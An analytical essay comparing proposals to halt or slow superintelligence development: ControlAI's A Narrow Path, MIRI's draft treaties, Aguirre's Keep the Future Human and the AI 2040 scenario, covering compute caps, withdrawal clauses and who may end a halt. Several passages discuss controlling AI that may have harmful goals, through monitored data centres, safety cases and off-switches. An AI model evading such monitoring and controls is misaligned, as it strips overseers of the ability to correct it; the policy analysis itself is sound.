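Much of this science would be about measurement. Developers know that ten times more computation will produce a more powerful model, but they can't predict when it will write software as well as a person or start to persuade people. Miotti compares this to the study of heat before anyone had a reliable measure of temperature. With a measure of intelligence, developers could work out what a system could do before building it.

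The executive summary gives each phase an aim but no formal test for moving on, and it doesn't name anyone to judge whether the world is ready. The closest thing to a test is in its description of Phase 2, which presupposes that the world has prevented rogue superintelligence and has a stable international system in place. Both conditions are hard to verify, since an oversight system that has lasted three years could fail in the fourth, and a secret project might go unnoticed until it succeeded.

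The first two phases would probably overlap. Phase 0 is supposed to prevent anyone in the world from developing superintelligence, but national laws can't do that until every country capable of building it has adopted them. Some of Phase 1's diplomacy would therefore have to happen before Phase 0 could achieve its aim.

### Where the twenty years come from

According to the plan's executive summary, the Phase 0 measures "should prevent" anyone from developing superintelligence for the next twenty years if governments carry them out correctly. This is a prediction about how well the measures would work. It doesn't set an expiry date for the ban or require a review in year twenty.

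Barnett and colleagues describe the plan as proposing national action and a treaty to prevent superintelligence "for two decades", which sounds more like the term of a treaty. But they summarize ControlAI's plan in only two sentences and mention no clause under which the treaty would expire. ControlAI's own wording, and Miotti's account of how his team chose the number, are better evidence of what the number means.

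Miotti calls the twenty-year figure "a forcing function". He argues that policy proposals are often too vague to test, and that a definite period made his team ask whether all their measures together would stop superintelligence for that long. He compares the exercise to working through a mathematical proof rather than having a general feeling that a policy would help.

When the host, Gus Docker, asked why the plan didn't choose five years or fifty, Miotti answered that governments are slow. Within the twenty years, they would have to pass national safety rules, set up international institutions, get the main AI powers to cooperate and lay the scientific foundations for safe transformative AI. He thinks they could do all this sooner, but people usually underestimate how long large projects take, and he thinks humanity must not miss this deadline. He accepts that some people might find twenty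 years too long. But he knows a few who find it too short, and he thinks people who know how long it takes to build institutions and new fields of science tend to agree with them.

His list includes work from all three phases, so the twenty years are the time allotted to the whole plan, not just to Phase 0.

A Narrow Path estimates that superintelligence could arrive in three to fifteen years without the proposed measures. The short end reflects a forecast by OpenAI's chief executive, and the long end allows for the possibility that larger training runs stop producing gains and progress depends on better algorithms. To keep superintelligence from arriving for twenty years, the measures would have to delay it by seventeen years in the first case and five in the second. Miotti doesn't think the exact forecast matters much, because even fifteen years is little time for governments to prepare.

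Docker then suggested that, in principle, nobody should build superintelligence until people had solved the problems of understanding and aligning it, and that twenty years was a figure for people to rally around. Miotti agreed. On this view, the ban should last until those problems are solved, and twenty years is an estimate of how long that will take. If they were still unsolved in year twenty, letting the ban lapse would make little sense, since Miotti expects everyone to lose if anyone builds superintelligence before people can control it.

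It is also unclear when the twenty years would start. They would end in 2044 if counted from the plan's publication, or in 2050 if the main AI powers adopted the measures in 2030 and the count began then. The plan can leave the start date open because the twenty years are a design target, whereas a treaty with a twenty-year term would have to specify one.

### Whether the measures could last

Phase 0 relies partly on compute thresholds, and Miotti accepts that compute is only a proxy for capability. He gives two examples of progress that a threshold can miss. The Chinchilla scaling laws showed developers how to better divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data, which greatly improved results. OpenAI's o1 gets better answers by using more compute when it responds, which a limit on training compute doesn't capture.

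Such gains could add up to far more over twenty years than in the five-year examples given for MAGIC. At the lowest rate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. After twenty years, it would have fallen by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take about 10^20, which a single chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second could complete in under three days. If the computation needed fell 3-fold each year, the total reduction would be a factor of 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, and the same chip would need just over a minute.

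A cap on training would probably make progress slower than these figures suggest, but a plan that aims at twenty years still can't depend on a threshold alone. Miotti calls for several layers of defence, including the ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems. The ban would close what may be the fastest route to better algorithms, but human researchers would still be free to find them more slowly.

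When a reader objected that this ban was too onerous, ControlAI replied that it had narrowed the definition. The ban covers only systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation, not software that people write by hand. This excludes most ordinary programs but still includes large language models, because developers set their weights by optimisation. If regulators applied the rule strictly, a company could not use a chatbot to help design its next model.

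The tools for enforcement are another weak point. Barnett and colleagues assess five plans that would halt or restrict dangerous AI work, including this one. They find that all five need substantial control over computing hardware, and that most also depend on technology with low readiness, meaning it lacks even a working prototype. This technology includes chips that can report their location or block forbidden uses.

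If governments wait until 2030 to adopt Phase 0, a twenty-year delay will be harder to enforce than it would have been in 2024. Barnett and his co-authors cite forecasts that computing power for AI will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. They want governments to start tracking AI hardware internationally soon, because inspectors will later have to find every chip sold before tracking begins.

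### How long GUARD would be exclusive

Exclusivity would begin once GUARD was allowed to do work forbidden to everyone else. Since GUARD belongs to Phase 1, this would happen some time after the first national restrictions. Exclusivity could continue through Phase 2, because the phases mark stages in the world's preparations and their definitions do not require GUARD to lose it when a new phase begins.

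GUARD's exclusive right could last for very different periods and still fit the plan's aims. If the main AI powers adopted the Phase 0 rules in 2028, the twenty-year target would run to 2048. If they then created GUARD by treaty in 2032 and its exclusive right ended in 2048, the right would have lasted 16 years. It would last only eight years if GUARD's members let licensed national laboratories do the same work from 2040, although the ban on superintelligence would continue. It would last 23 years if members kept it until the science was finished and that took until 2055.

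How long exclusivity would last depends largely on who builds transformative AI in Phase 2. The summary describes this as a task for "humanity", which could mean GUARD working on everyone's behalf or many laboratories working under common safety rules. If many laboratories build it, exclusivity could end when Phase 2 begins. If GUARD builds it, exclusivity would matter most during Phase 2, because GUARD would have systems far more useful than anything outsiders were allowed to make.

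GUARD's exclusive right would probably have an upper limit too. Miotti's warning that everyone loses if superintelligence arrives too early applies as much to an international laboratory as to a company, and he leaves superintelligence out of Phase 2. GUARD's exclusive right would then cover only systems above the limit for outsiders and below the point where the ban also applies to GUARD. Raising the lower limit would shrink that range, and if the two limits met, GUARD would have no exclusive right left.

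The executive summary doesn't mention GUARD, so it doesn't specify GUARD's compute thresholds, who would oversee it or who would receive its results. It also has no rule for ending or reviewing an exclusive right, or for letting a member state withdraw. But a summary of a few paragraphs is unlikely to include treaty clauses, so these omissions are little evidence of whether ControlAI wants the right to be temporary or permanent.

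GUARD's funding could affect how long its monopoly lasts. One reader of the plan suggested that GUARD raise money as companies do, by selling shares and access to its models, which might win over the industry. It would also give shareholders a reason to oppose ending the monopoly. A laboratory funded by government contributions would have less to lose from competitors, though its staff and host country might still want to keep its special status.

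### Objections to the plan

Docker raised the worry that a body able to control what everyone on Earth may develop would have unacceptable, authoritarian power. Miotti replied that people already live with such rules, since nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard or make biological weapons, and that few regard this as tyranny. He acknowledged that safety has downsides, including slower progress.

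The comparison with nuclear weapons supports a ban on superintelligence, but it fits a permanent ban better than a twenty-year one, since no government plans to legalise private nuclear weapons later. It is a weaker defence of GUARD, because several rival states have nuclear weapons and can deter one another, while GUARD, as an exclusive project, would have no rival to deter it. Anyone who fears concentrated power could accept Miotti's argument for the ban and still want a firm limit on how long GUARD alone is exempt from it.

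In June 2025, Apart Research held an event at which participants looked for flaws in the plan. Giftson T (2025), in *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems*, criticised Phase 0 for its lack of incentives for states to join the treaty system. Miotti does want the international system to benefit all participants, but that is an aim of Phase 1. A government might have to restrain its own companies for years before it received anything in return, and could reasonably wait to see whether others went first.

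Offering states a share in GUARD's results from the outset could help. It would also make the length of exclusivity part of the bargain, because a country that gave up its own frontier programme would want to know for how long.

A country that joins the treaty may not stay for the full twenty years. While it depends on imported AI chips, it has good reason to comply, because its suppliers could cut it off. But twenty years is long enough for it to learn to make advanced chips itself, and it would then have much less to lose by leaving.

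Enforcement would also vary between countries. The plan relies on national regulators with some independence from politicians, which is difficult to arrange in a one-party state such as China. Competent regulators under international inspection might be a more realistic goal there, as in China's civil nuclear industry. The twenty-year prediction depends on correct execution, so lax enforcement in one capable country could make it wrong.

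### ControlAI's later campaign

ControlAI has since turned the plan into a political campaign. Under *The Direct Institutional Plan* (DIP), citizens and organisations lobby lawmakers, officials and the media in their own countries. The first countries to respond would pass domestic laws against superintelligence, then build support for an international treaty. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* presents the campaign as an application of the principles in *A Narrow Path*.

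This keeps the order of the original phases, with national rules before international ones. It also means that several countries could have bans on superintelligence, starting on different dates, for years before any laboratory had an exclusive right. If Britain passed its law in 2027 and the United States in 2032, a treaty providing twenty years of protection would have to specify whether that period began on one of those dates or on a new one.

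## MIRI's proposed agreements: a halt that lasts until conditions are met

ControlAI chose twenty years by estimating how long the necessary preparations would take. MIRI's proposals for a halt don't set a number of years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement, written for MIRI, that would stop AI from becoming more capable until people can develop it safely.

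An earlier draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The two drafts share much of their wording but give different governments the power to end the halt.

### What the halt would cover

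The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the limit the MAGIC paper also suggested. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them are free to download.

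The agreement exempts no developer, so there would be no exclusive project. The coalition's technical body could permit larger runs for self-driving cars, medical technology, safety tests and other activities it considered safe, but these exceptions are for kinds of work that any member might do. Members' one privilege over outsiders would be owning AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, but no member could use those chips to build more advanced general-purpose AI.

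Members would move large groups of chips into monitored facilities. Unmonitored clusters could have at most the computing power of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Together, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, and therefore about two years to reach 10^24.

Better algorithms would weaken this limit, as they would MAGIC's. If algorithms improved 3-fold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to less than one within three years to have the same effect. The agreement would therefore also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list.

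One critic thinks a limit of 16 chips is too strict. He calculates that 16 chips would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. He suggests allowing 64 chips, which would take about fifty years even if algorithms became ten times more efficient. But if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would improve tenfold in just over two years. After five years, 64 chips could train an equivalent model in about two years. The larger limit would be safe for decades only if the restrictions on research kept algorithms from improving this quickly.

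### The conditions for ending the halt

Scher and colleagues intend the agreement to last until AI development is "no longer catastrophically dangerous", which they say could take decades. They suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions, though they leave the details open to debate:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they work on.
- There is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
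- Strong controls prevent people from misusing AI or spreading dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project exists to develop AI with due caution.

Governments might also want to deal with unemployment, concentrated power or instability between countries first.

The first condition would be hard to judge. During the halt, researchers could study only older models and new ones below the limit, but Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems, where a failure could be irreversible. Even ten years of success with weaker models might not show that the methods would work on superintelligence, so a cautious government could still refuse to lift the halt.

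Under the fourth condition, a joint project would come at the end of the halt, whereas MAGIC's laboratory and its ban on outsiders would begin together. Members could set up the project while the restrictions were in force, but it could not advance general AI beyond the limits until those limits were lifted or changed.

It is unclear whether the project would then have an exclusive right. If the coalition lifted the restrictions for everyone, the project would be one developer among several. If it lifted them only for the project, exclusivity would begin when the halt ended and last for a period the proposal doesn't specify.

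An appendix describes six possible stages, from early cooperation between the United States and China to the safe creation of superintelligence. It presents them as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation. In the fifth stage, countries work on alignment and on problems such as misuse and concentrated power. In the sixth, "the world" puts the solutions into practice. The appendix gives no dates for the stages and doesn't name a developer for the last one.

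None of the four conditions is in the draft agreement's articles on amendment, review and duration. The preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", which implies that the prohibition might end if conditions changed, but Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. If governments signed the draft as written, meeting all four conditions would not end the halt unless someone also changed the agreement.

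### The October 2025 statement

In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported the work and scientists widely agreed that it would be safe and controllable, according to a shorter version of the MIRI paper that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented at a conference in 2026. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, including researchers and public figures.

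The conference paper presents MIRI's agreement as an example of how this ban could work in practice. Neither the ban nor the agreement has an end date, and both would end partly on the basis of scientific consensus. The statement requires consensus that superintelligence will be developed safely, which depends on who builds it and how careful they are. MIRI's second condition concerns only whether the alignment methods work, although its other conditions cover misuse and the conduct of the joint project.

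The larger difference is that MIRI's suggested conditions don't include public support. The draft agreement doesn't require a referendum or any other test of public opinion before the restrictions end. If scientists agreed in 2045 that superintelligence was safe to build, but most people still opposed building it, the statement's ban would remain, while governments could lift MIRI's halt without breaking the agreement.

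The statement's ban is also narrower. It covers superintelligence, whereas the MIRI agreement would stop most progress in general-purpose AI well before that point. A person could sign the statement and still want companies to train models above 10^24 FLOP. The statement also doesn't say who would measure scientific consensus or public support, which is reasonable for a short public appeal, but a treaty would have to specify this.

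### Who could lift the restrictions

Under the November 2025 agreement, an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China would decide whether to end the halt. The council would act by consensus, so either country could keep the halt in place for as long as it wanted. The two could add other members, but MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the agreement says the council may "perhaps ultimately" consist of only those two.

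The council could end the halt by amending the agreement. An amendment would take effect as soon as all council members agreed, without a vote by the rest of the coalition. Other states could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them.

The restrictions could also loosen gradually. The technical body could raise the training limits without a formal amendment, unless a council member vetoed the change. Higher limits could permit larger models, but Article I would still forbid members to develop superintelligence or do work that materially advances towards it. The council would have to amend Article I before anyone could lawfully build superintelligence.

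The book's draft treaty spreads these powers more widely. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states.

| Matter | Draft treaty published with the book | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the training limits | Majority vote of the 15-member council | Technical body proposes; any council member can veto |
| Allowing specific runs above 10^24 FLOP | Two-thirds vote of the council | Technical body decides; any council member can veto |
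| Amending the main articles | Every member state must accept | Consensus of the council, initially the United States and China |
| Review | Conference every three years | Conference every three years |
| Term | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice | 12 months' notice |

Under the book's treaty, ten council members make a quorum, and a majority of those voting can change the training limits. Six states could therefore raise the limits even if the United States and China both objected. But any one member state could block an amendment to the ban on superintelligence, because an amendment the council recommends passes only if no member state rejects it within 90 days.

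The later agreement removes the small states' veto, which makes the halt easier to end once the United States and China agree to end it, but harder to loosen when they don't agree. Scher and colleagues chose a small council so that the agreement could respond quickly to changes in AI. The notes to the book's treaty acknowledge that states may not trust a powerful central organisation to act independently of its strongest members.

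Another risk is that the council's two members, the United States and China, could amend the agreement to exempt a joint laboratory of their own while keeping the ban on everyone else. The halt would become an exclusive project, and no other member of the agreement would have a vote on whether to create it or when to end it. Scher and colleagues don't propose this, but their amendment article would allow it.

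Under both drafts, a conference of the member states would assess every three years how the agreement was working. The review is not a deadline, because the halt would continue if the conference reached no decision. A single state that benefited from the halt could wait through repeated reviews.

In either draft, the head of the technical staff could lower the training limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. If a new algorithm suddenly made smaller runs dangerous, a majority of the council could keep the stricter limit under the book's treaty, but under the November 2025 agreement the old limit would return if the United States and China disagreed about what to do.

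### Leaving without regaining the right to build

A state could withdraw from either version if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or permanently disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Inspectors would check that it could no longer develop dangerous AI.

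A country that withdrew from the agreement would still not be free to train large models. The remaining members could act against it if credible evidence showed that it was trying to build superintelligence. They would normally start with sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but the agreement also permits cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes.

A CERN-style withdrawal clause could encourage a state to leave and restart its own AI programme. In theory, MIRI's version removes most of that incentive, but it would be much harder to enforce against the United States or China than against a small country that imports its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They suggest that worried governments could also install switches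 that let each side shut down the other's data centres, or keep important hardware in third countries.

### Why five years might be too short

Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk compared with the current race, but might not be long enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. If solving it takes thirty years, a five-year pause would end with the main problem unsolved. They want an agreement that can last for decades, even if governments later decide that a shorter halt is enough.

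MIRI also wants to solve problems other than alignment. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would probably need years to prepare for mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. It is hard to predict how long any of this would take.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an August 2025 talk about an earlier draft, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but can't see it, so it makes sense to brake early. He contrasted this with plans in which American companies race ahead of China and then have only a couple of months to solve their safety problems.

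This is a good argument for starting a halt before anyone knows exactly where the danger begins. It is a weaker argument for any particular length, because the same uncertainty means no one can tell when it would be safe to resume.

MIRI sees a use for short pauses. Its *Summary* of its earlier paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggests that governments might agree to one after an AI disaster that made the danger obvious, and could use the time to arrange a stable, long-term moratorium.

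Scher and colleagues consider it an irresponsible gamble to pause only briefly and rely on AI systems to do the alignment research, though they accept that this might work if developers were far more careful than they are now. Early systems might not be able to solve the hardest problems, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also need good reason to trust the research, or some way to get useful work from systems they didn't trust.

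A critic of the agreement accepts that the world might need to halt for decades but thinks the paper sometimes treats this as certain. How long the halt needs to last affects what governments should do during it. If alignment might be solvable in eight years, rules that slow alignment research could be harmful. If it will take at least thirty, avoiding dangerous experiments matters more than saving a few years.

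### How the halt could end early

Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last as long as necessary but admit that this may not be practical. A country outside it could build superintelligence, or a member could do so in secret. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted without worldwide enforcement, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to reach the same level.

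Suspicion alone could end the halt, even if none of the conditions for ending it safely had been met. If American leaders came to believe that a hidden foreign project was close to superintelligence, they might have to choose between letting it finish and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues recognise that governments could face this choice.

A technical advance could have the same effect. The authors cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another advance of that size could make permitted training runs dangerous before inspectors noticed. A different approach to AI that needed few specialised chips could make most of the monitoring useless.

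Delay makes these problems worse. The agreement assumes that nobody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by being run. Once such a model exists, governments would need more intrusive controls on how people use existing models, as well as stopping new training. In 2025, the authors thought their plan would probably work if governments adopted it soon, but warned that this could change.

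The agreement would leave existing chips in place so that people could keep using today's AI, but this would also make the halt easier to break. If members dismantled their chips and factories, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others time to respond. With the chips still in monitored data centres, a government that expelled the inspectors could start training much sooner.

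Giving an agreement unlimited duration does little to prevent any of this. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, like the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, had no expiry date, but the United States left it in 2019, citing Russian violations.

### Does the agreement have an exit plan?

The sharpest public disagreement over duration is between supporters of MIRI's halt and supporters of "Plan A". Under Plan A, governments would also cooperate to stop the race, but they would let AI become more capable slowly, under close control, and use it for safety research. Plan A's supporters object that MIRI has no exit plan.

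The name probably comes from Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). His Plan A relies on strong international cooperation to provide about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled transition to much more powerful AI. His Plan B assumes less cooperation and gives the leading developers only one to three years. The debate predates AI 2040, which is a separate plan from Greenblatt's, although *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* uses the same kind of lettering.

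The notes to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty partly support the objection. They explain that the draft deliberately leaves out any shared vision of how AI development should eventually continue, because agreeing on one would be an additional, difficult step and governments can agree to stop the race without it. Governments could negotiate a way forward separately while the treaty was in force.

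A defender of the halt replied that the treaty does have a way out, because it creates a governing body that can change the rules. That body could approve further development once researchers produce credible safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The defender argued that it would be a mistake to write detailed conditions today, because people would know much more by then.

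A supporter of Plan A answered that if the governing body starts approving more advanced AI, the result is essentially Plan A. On this view, the two sides disagree mainly about what evidence should be enough for approval. Supporters of Plan A would accept a safety case showing that people can control an AI system even if it has harmful goals. They think researchers could then use that system to speed up alignment research. Many supporters of a halt think any AI capable of solving the hardest alignment problems would already be too dangerous to trust.

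The two sides also disagree about how long international cooperation can last. One supporter of Plan A reported that such arrangements often broke down in simulated negotiations, and worried about what could change over thirty years. If cooperation is likely to last only ten years, it makes sense to use the most capable AI that people can control to do as much safety research as possible in that time. If it could last thirty, there is less reason to risk using such capable AI. The simulations are weak evidence for either figure, since the supporter didn't describe how they worked or why the arrangements failed.

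Critics also fear that banning AI research would slow alignment research and so lengthen the halt. A defender suggested that safety researchers who needed more computing power could ask the governing body for it, and independent experts could check whether the request was justified. The drafts would allow this because they permit exceptions for safety evaluations and other work considered safe. But these are discretionary, and under the November 2025 agreement either the United States or China could veto an exception.

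MIRI's drafts contain a procedure for ending the halt, as their defenders say, but the critics are right that it includes no test for when to end it. The amendment articles don't mention safety cases or require the council to consider one, so the council could reject a strong case or approve a weak one. Under the November 2025 agreement, the council would have to explain any amendment it proposed to the other members, but not a decision to leave the halt in place.

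An added clause could connect the conditions to the procedure by requiring the technical body to report at each three-yearly review whether each condition had been met, and requiring the council to explain any decision to continue the halt. The United States and China would keep their vetoes, but other countries could see whether either was prolonging the halt for reasons unrelated to safety.

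## Keep the Future Human and AI 2040: delay without an exclusive developer

MIRI's draft agreements would stop every developer, although the United States and China could later exempt a laboratory of their own. Two other plans would delay the most dangerous systems but leave the permitted work open to many developers. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes worldwide caps on the computation used to train and run AI that would stay in place until governments agreed to lift them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a deal in which companies in several countries advance slowly under a shared limit, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

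Neither plan lets a single body build AI that everyone else is barred from building, so neither has a period of exclusivity. But both raise the question of when to relax a limit on AI and who decides, which the founders of an exclusive project would also face.

### What Aguirre would forbid

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. AlphaFold is highly intelligent in this sense but works only on proteins. GPT-4 is general, but it needs supervision and falls short of human experts. Aguirre thinks people can probably manage systems that lack at least one of these properties. He calls them Tool AI and wants companies to keep building them.

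He treats superintelligence and AGI differently. Superintelligence would be banned worldwide by two caps:

- No more than 10^27 FLOP could go into any output of an AI system, counting both its training and the work of producing the output.
- No system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, which by Aguirre's rough conversion is the output of about 100,000 H100 chips.

If a developer trains a model on a larger model's answers, the larger model's training also counts toward the first cap, so a company couldn't evade the cap by training a small model on the output of a forbidden one. The second cap limits how much computation a system can do in a given time when it runs, which a cap on training alone would not limit.

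The training cap is a thousand times higher than the 10^24 FLOP in the MAGIC and MIRI proposals. When Aguirre published it in March 2025, nobody had trained a model with that much compute. But the largest training runs of 2025 used about half that amount, and if they kept growing fivefold a year, they would have passed the cap within about five months. Since the cap applies to running models as well as training them, a government that adopted it now might have to order companies to withdraw systems already in use.

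AGI below the caps would need a licence, with requirements that depend on how many of the three properties a system has:

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
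| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan by a national authority | Approved safety case with guarantees, including a permanent off-switch |
| Above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Any developer could apply for a licence. A French company and a Korean one could both hold licences for AGI if each satisfied its own government and the authorities wherever it released its system.

Regulation takes years to write, so Aguirre wants legislatures to begin with liability. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if nobody proved negligence. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could face only ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used at most a tenth of the computation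 the caps allow. Aguirre hopes this would persuade companies not to build AGI until they could make it safe.

### How governments could lift the caps

Aguirre's example of how to introduce the caps begins with a pause in the United States. The government would ask companies not to start any training run above 10^27 FLOP and urge other countries to do the same, warning that it might lift the American pause if they refused. This first restriction could therefore end within months, for reasons unrelated to safety.

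Within about a year, American regulators would require companies to register all runs above 10^25 FLOP. They would also require chip makers to build in controls that make large clusters stop working without regular permission. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency and its member states would agree on the caps, and the member states would give them legal force.

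The agency could later lower the caps to offset better algorithms, or raise them if that was safe. Aguirre suggests "provable safety guarantees" as the standard for raising them. Under his licensing table, systems above the caps stay illegal until an international agreement lifts the caps. He gives no date or voting rule for this, so it is unclear whether one country could block an increase, as the United States or China could under MIRI's 2025 agreement.

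He also wants humanity to go further only with a deep scientific understanding of AI, institutions able to govern it, and a global discussion that includes the general public. His example omits these conditions, so an agency that followed only the example could raise the caps on technical grounds without consulting the public.

The conditions may be impossible to meet for superintelligence. Aguirre compares a person trying to control a superintelligence to a fern trying to control General Motors. Even if the company's rules required it to obey the fern, the fern could not understand or keep up with what the company did. He has some hope that a very different kind of AI might have mathematically provable safety properties. Unless someone invents one, the ban on superintelligence would in practice be permanent, although developers might get licences for controllable AGI much sooner.

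Aguirre thinks a long wait would do little harm compared with the risk of rushing. If AGI has great benefits, nearly everyone can still enjoy them later, whereas a fatal mistake can't be undone. He cites the economist Michael Webb, who thinks models no larger than GPT-4 could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth. He accepts that waiting would delay some medical advances and that this is a real harm. It would mainly affect people who are already old or ill, who may die before a 20-year delay ends.

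### Room for an international project

Aguirre doesn't propose an exclusive project, but in a footnote he says he would also endorse *A Narrow Path*, which he describes as sending all frontier development through one international body. He thinks that would take even more political will and coordination than his own plan.

Aguirre can also imagine AGI going well if people built it carefully, under control, and with the agreement of many of those affected, though he thinks present conditions rule this out. An international laboratory might fit that description, but he doesn't mention one there. Governments could exempt such a laboratory from the caps, but Aguirre has no rule for such an exemption, so the laboratory's founders would have to decide how long the exemption lasted.

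He does object to a national project, because an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI would probably inspire a Chinese one and make international limits much harder to negotiate. He also thinks it safer for a government to control how much computation companies use than to merge with them and own the most powerful AI itself. But he expects that AGI would be easier to keep from developing into superintelligence if only a few developers had it and none felt pressure to race. That is a reason to centralise development, provided the developers don't misuse their power.

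### How long the caps would work

Aguirre himself raises the main objection to his timetable. He cites a study which found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If the most capable AI systems improved at that rate, he writes, a computation limit would not be useful for very long. Like MAGIC's threshold, the training cap would have to keep falling to hold developers to the same capability. At a 2.5-fold yearly improvement, it would fall to about 10^25 FLOP after five years, the level at which his plan initially requires only reporting. After ten years it would be about 10^23 FLOP, which a thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, could reach in three days. If the yearly improvement were 10-fold, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the cap would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP in five years.

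Aguirre replies that the caps would still provide valuable time and give governments control over the process. The agency could lower them, and the licensing rules would apply to a dangerous system even if it needed little computation. This is a good answer for companies that obey the law, but it is less convincing for secret projects, because inspectors could no longer find them by looking for large clusters. Aguirre expects the caps to become harder to maintain over the next decade, so they could fail long before anyone satisfied his conditions for lifting them.

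### The deal in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project is a non-profit research group that previously published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in disaster. *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks governments should do instead. Its six authors, listed in *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, include Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt. Its subtitle is "Plan A", a name Greenblatt had already used in 2025 for his own strategy.

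The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A*. In the late 2020s, the American government realises that it can't control AI while racing China. It proposes joint regulation, and China accepts, partly because China is behind and would prefer an enforced tie. The scenario assumes that American leaders consistently make good decisions, while other governments follow their own interests and sometimes try to cheat.

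The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect. The authors estimate that these steps would account for 98.5% of existing chips. A country with five million chips could still hide 75,000. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, the hidden chips would take about 13 months to reach Aguirre's training cap.

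According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial guide that quotes the scenario at length, the whole world stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under rules that require frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. The companies keep the weights secret so a hidden project can't use them.

Existing companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, do the training. A ceiling limits how capable their systems may become, and both governments raise it at the same time and by the same amount. In outline, the restrictions change as follows:

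| Period in the scenario | What is allowed | What permits the next step |
|---|---|---|
| From the late 2020s | Running existing models, but no new training | The United States and China agree on rules and inspections |
| Early 2030s | Training below a rising ceiling | Both governments raise the ceiling together |
| Mid-2030s | Using AI about as able as the best human experts, but nothing beyond it | Researchers become very certain that the AI is fully aligned |
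| About 2040 | Giving aligned AI the final say over matters such as nuclear launches | The AI has a method of alignment that will work for superintelligence |
| Soon afterwards | Superintelligence | |

The pause in the mid-2030s comes just before the most dangerous step, from AI that outperforms top human experts to superintelligence. AI 2040 estimates that this step would take only two months without restrictions. During the pause, companies keep their systems in guarded data centres, where people and other AI systems monitor them. Researchers use the companies' systems to work on alignment, but don't rely on them being trustworthy.

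This slowdown is much milder than MIRI's halt. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to the introduction to Kokotajlo's interview in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

### Why the scenario ends in 2040

AI 2040 calls its scenario a recommendation. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in that scenario, but the deal does not set that year as a deadline. Without action by the two governments, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, so the delay is ten years.

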